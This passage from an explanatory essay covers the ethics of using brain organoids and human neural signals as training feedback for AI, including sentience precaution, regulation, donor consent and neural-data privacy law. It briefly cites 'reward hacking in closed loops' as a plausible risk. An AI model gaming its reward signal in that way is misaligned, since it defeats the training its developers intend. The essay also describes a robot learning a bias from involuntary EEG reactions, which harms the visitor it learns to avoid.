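One of the DishBrain researchers told Cosmos that the cultures "have no sense of reward and punishment". If this is right, nothing in the game is good or bad for the culture, which greatly reduces the ethical concern. It would also mean that the culture makes no judgements that could be used to train an AI.

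### Precaution and its critics

The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls something a *sentience candidate* if the evidence makes sentience a realistic possibility that it would be irresponsible to ignore. He proposes protecting candidates in proportion to the risk, even before anyone knows whether they are sentient.

Birch and his colleagues applied this approach to crabs, lobsters and octopuses, using eight criteria, some about the animal's nervous system and others about its behaviour. Their review influenced the decision to protect these animals in British law. Organoids are harder to assess because they have so little behaviour. They can't guard an injury or give up a good shelter to avoid a shock, as a crab can. Birch and Heather Browning have suggested bringing organoids within the laws on animal research. Other ethicists would regulate them by developmental age, as if they were fetuses.

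The Nuffield Council on Bioethics found a broad scientific consensus that current organoids are not sentient, and concluded that new legislation would be premature. It wants a framework for recognising sentience candidates, and identifying one could trigger an extra ethical review. The factors it lists include greater biological complexity, connection to a computer that lets the tissue interact with its surroundings, and research intended to reproduce pain responses. An organoid built as a critic would have the computer connection and might need the other two, so it would be among the first considered for that review.

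Harris's group makes the opposite complaint, that speculation about consciousness draws attention away from existing problems. In their table of risks, they class biased algorithms, differences between batches of organoids, and the use of people's data without consent as "observed". They class reward hacking in closed loops as "plausible", meaning credible but not yet seen in these systems, and consciousness as only "possible", with no evidence for or against it. They warn that laws based on a merely possible risk could lead to unjustified bans, and they would rather strengthen the protection of animals that are clearly sentient.

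This is a good argument about priorities today. A laboratory that wants to reduce suffering should start with its rats. Harris and colleagues also accept that speculation can be useful for identifying early warning signs, so they are closer to Birch than they first appear. The argument weakens if someone sets out to build an organoid that cares what happens to it, because something very like the capacity to be harmed would then be a requirement of the project rather than a remote side effect.

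Muotri thinks it may be inevitable that brain organoids will reach a level resembling what people take as evidence of consciousness. He would then regulate their use much like animal research, requiring researchers to justify how many they use and setting rules on whether to anaesthetise them before disposal. He discloses a stake in a company that works with brain organoids. His proposal would settle how to treat a conscious organoid, but a reviewer would still have to decide whether training a machine justifies creating one.

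### Guidance and commercial computing

The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) publishes the field's main professional guidelines, which sort experiments by the review they need, from reporting only to prohibition. The latest revisions (ISSCR, 2025) apply only to embryo models made from stem cells, so they add nothing about neural organoids or computing with them. Some participants at the Asilomar meeting doubted that the society revises its guidelines often enough, or that questions such as sentience fall within its expertise.

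The Asilomar participants discussed biocomputing, the use of living neurons to process information. They agreed that the field needs continuous monitoring but did not decide who should do it, and their report is not binding. *Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research* (Ishida, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) offers recommendations from an Asia-Pacific working group. Kagan works for Cortical Labs, so the industry is already helping to draft proposals for its own oversight.

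In Britain, the Human Tissue Act 2004 does not cover material made from human cells outside the body. The health research regulator, HRA (2026), considers organoid research part of its remit if it involves people or their tissue. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommends guidance for private as well as public research, and wants academic and commercial institutions to log every organoid project. The guidance does not exist yet, but in July 2026 the British Neuroscience Association's *BNA helps shape national best practice for neural organoid research* (2026) described early discussions towards it.

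FinalSpark already charges about $1,000 a month for remote use of its neural cultures and does not require users to disclose their purpose. Cortical Labs sells a device containing cultured neurons for about $35,000. A developer in one country could therefore train software on tissue in another without belonging to a research institution in either. The British proposals would do little about this, although the Nuffield Council also wants British tissue banks to refuse requests from abroad for uses that would break British law or ethical standards.

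### What cell donors agreed to

Most human organoids start with skin, blood or hair cells from an adult, or with an embryo left over from fertility treatment. Donors usually give broad consent to research, and laboratories can store the resulting cells for years. A donor who gave skin for heart disease research may never have imagined that her cells could become neurons connected to a computer.

The Asilomar participants thought biocomputing was one of the uses that might trouble donors. Some people object to human-machine hybrids on religious or moral grounds, and others want human brain tissue treated with dignity. The participants reached no consensus on how specific consent should be, because asking permission for every use could make research unworkable. *Neural organoids* recommends that consent forms mention organoids where researchers can realistically foresee that use. By this standard,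 new forms should probably mention biocomputing too, since companies already sell it.

*Brain organoids and organoid intelligence*, by Hartung, Morales Pantoja and Smirnova, describes a 2023 declaration by supporters of organoid computing that calls for the protection of donors' interests. In a US study, some participants felt that a metaphysical connection remained between a donor and organoids grown from her cells. A donor who felt this way might believe that an AI trained on value signals from her organoid had learned her values. The organoid would carry her genes but none of her memories or opinions, and the consent form should say so. Her genes are a more practical concern, because they can identify her and her relatives.

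### Privacy law and neural data

A person whose brain serves as a critic reveals what attracts, frightens or disgusts her. Harris and colleagues think debates about "mind-reading" and special rights for the brain have focused on far-fetched scenarios. Current decoders are crude, but many readings can make up for poor accuracy. Even these decoders might therefore reveal how someone usually reacts to a politician, for example.

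Several legislatures have started to protect such data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, a maker of EEG headsets, to delete a former senator's recordings. Colorado and California added neural data to their consumer privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut passed their own protections in 2025. UNESCO's member states adopted a legally non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025.

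These laws may not cover every value signal. Colorado's rule on neural data applies only if someone uses the data, or intends to use it, to identify a person, so a company that used EEG solely to mark a robot's moves might fall outside it. California's law has no such condition, but it mainly lets people limit how businesses use their sensitive data and does not require consent in advance. It also excludes information inferred from non-neural data. An fNIRS headband measures blood oxygen, from which software infers neural activity, so lawyers could argue over whether the law covers the headband's data.

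### Consenting to a reaction

An error-related potential appears before the person can decide whether to give feedback, but a volunteer can still agree to let a developer record such involuntary responses and use them for a stated purpose. Similarly, a patient can agree to a blood test although she has no control over her cholesterol.

A person can consent to an AI learning from their neural signals and still reject some of the attitudes it learns to act on. Suppose a woman lets a household robot learn from her EEG, and she tenses whenever a visitor with a foreign accent speaks. She is ashamed of this and treats him warmly, but the robot learns to keep away from him. If she had given feedback with a button instead, she could have thought first and pressed "good" when the robot brought him tea. The robot's behavior also affects the visitor, who never consented to the arrangement.

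A developer could reduce the problem by showing her the decoded marks and letting her delete any she disagrees with. This brings her considered judgement back into the training, but it takes time that the brain signal was supposed to save her. She could review only the marks that changed the robot's behaviour most, or pause the recording when visitors come.

She also needs a way to withdraw. Deleting her recordings does not delete what the robot learned from them, and if several people trained it, it may be impossible to separate her influence from theirs. To be sure of removing her influence, the developer would have to return to a version of the robot from before her first session and retrain it without her data.
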